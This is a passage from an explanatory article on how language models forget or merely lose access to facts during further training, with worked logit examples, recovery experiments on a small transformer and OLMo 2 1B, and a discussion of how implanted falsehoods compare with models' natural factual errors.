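change in a logit for Milan = change for Bergadena × similarity of the two places

Suppose that, for Milan, the model gives "Italy" a logit of 12 and "Greece" a logit of 10. Suppose also that learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the logit of "Greece" by 4 for Bergadena. With a similarity of 0.71, the logit of "Greece" for Milan rises by 2.84 to 12.84, so the model answers "Greece". With a similarity of 0.45, it would reach only 11.8, and the model would still answer "Italy".

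In this simplified picture, the link from Milan to Italy is intact, but another answer scores higher, as Sydney did over Canberra. Kaplan and colleagues say only that some of the errors may reflect weaker recall instead of loss, and they did not test whether the old facts could be recovered. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) also interprets forgetting as lost access, but acknowledges that its evidence is indirect and comes from the probability of one statement per fact.

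### Old facts that come back

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026, *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*) directly tested whether facts were lost or only inaccessible. They trained a small transformer on invented biographies of two groups of people. The hometowns, employers and other answers for group A came from one list, and the answers for group B came from another. They then trained the network only on new people, with answers from group B's list.

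Recall of the facts about group A collapsed, partly recovered, and then slowly declined. The new training text contained nothing about group A, so the model must have still held the recovered facts when it failed to recall them.

The collapse comes from a shift that all the old facts share. Early in the new training, every answer comes from list B, so the updates push all hidden states towards that list. Suppose that one person's hometown is Boston, from list A:

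| City | List | Logit before | Logit after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston (right) | A | 12 | 12 |
| Denver | A | 9 | 9 |
| Leeds | B | 10 | 13 |

The network now answers "Leeds" but still ranks Boston above Denver, so it retains the information that distinguishes this person's hometown from others on the list. When the researchers subtracted the average change in logits from each old fact, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

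The recovery depends on a step that rescales each hidden state to a fixed length, so a large shared shift shrinks the part specific to each person. Once the network has learned the new people's individual answers, the shift interferes with them, and further training reduces it. But changes specific to each old fact keep accumulating and cause the lasting loss.

Palit and colleagues found a similar collapse in OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained model, on facts it had previously answered correctly. Recall recovered by itself when the new facts concerned invented people with randomly assigned answers, but not when they concerned real products, whose type hints at the manufacturer. In both cases, removing the single strongest direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Because the edit uses no information about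 the old answers, the recovery is strong evidence that much of the initial loss was a loss of access to facts the model still held.

It may not explain the losses that Gekhman and Kaplan found. Palit and colleagues chose new answers that did not overlap with those of the old facts they tracked. When the small transformer's new facts used answers from both sets, recall of the old facts declined steadily and did not recover. Gekhman and Kaplan's fine-tuning experiments used the same kinds of answers, such as countries, for old and new facts, so more of the damage could be permanent.

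### Taught falsehoods and ordinary mistakes

Random wrong sums are the least like ordinary factual errors. "Sydney" is a plausible answer with links to Australia, whereas 7143 has no connection to 3012 + 2473. Bob's mistakes are more plausible, but they depend on a name that signals which answer to give, and an ordinary question about Australia contains no such signal.

Invented facts may also behave differently from real ones. Gekhman and colleagues avoided fake facts in their fine-tuning experiment for this reason. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* includes among its limitations the use of invented facts that conflict with the model's existing knowledge.

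Training on synthetic documents most closely resembles how models learn common misconceptions, which also come from many texts that take them for granted. The implanted claims that the strict probe could not separate from truths were the most plausible ones. This fits the earlier finding that probes do worst on errors like "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace, which draw on a real association. A probe trained on implanted falsehoods that are easy to spot could therefore seem much more accurate than it would be on models' own mistakes.

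The order of training still differs. The model sees synthetic documents after it has learned the truth, in a concentrated batch with nothing to contradict them, whereas web text mixes true and false claims about the same subject from the start. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) identifies only two notable earlier studies of conflicts inside a model caused by contradictory training data. A test closer to web training would mix texts naming Canberra and texts naming Sydney in known proportions throughout a model's original training, then check whether the models that answer "Sydney" also hold Canberra internally.
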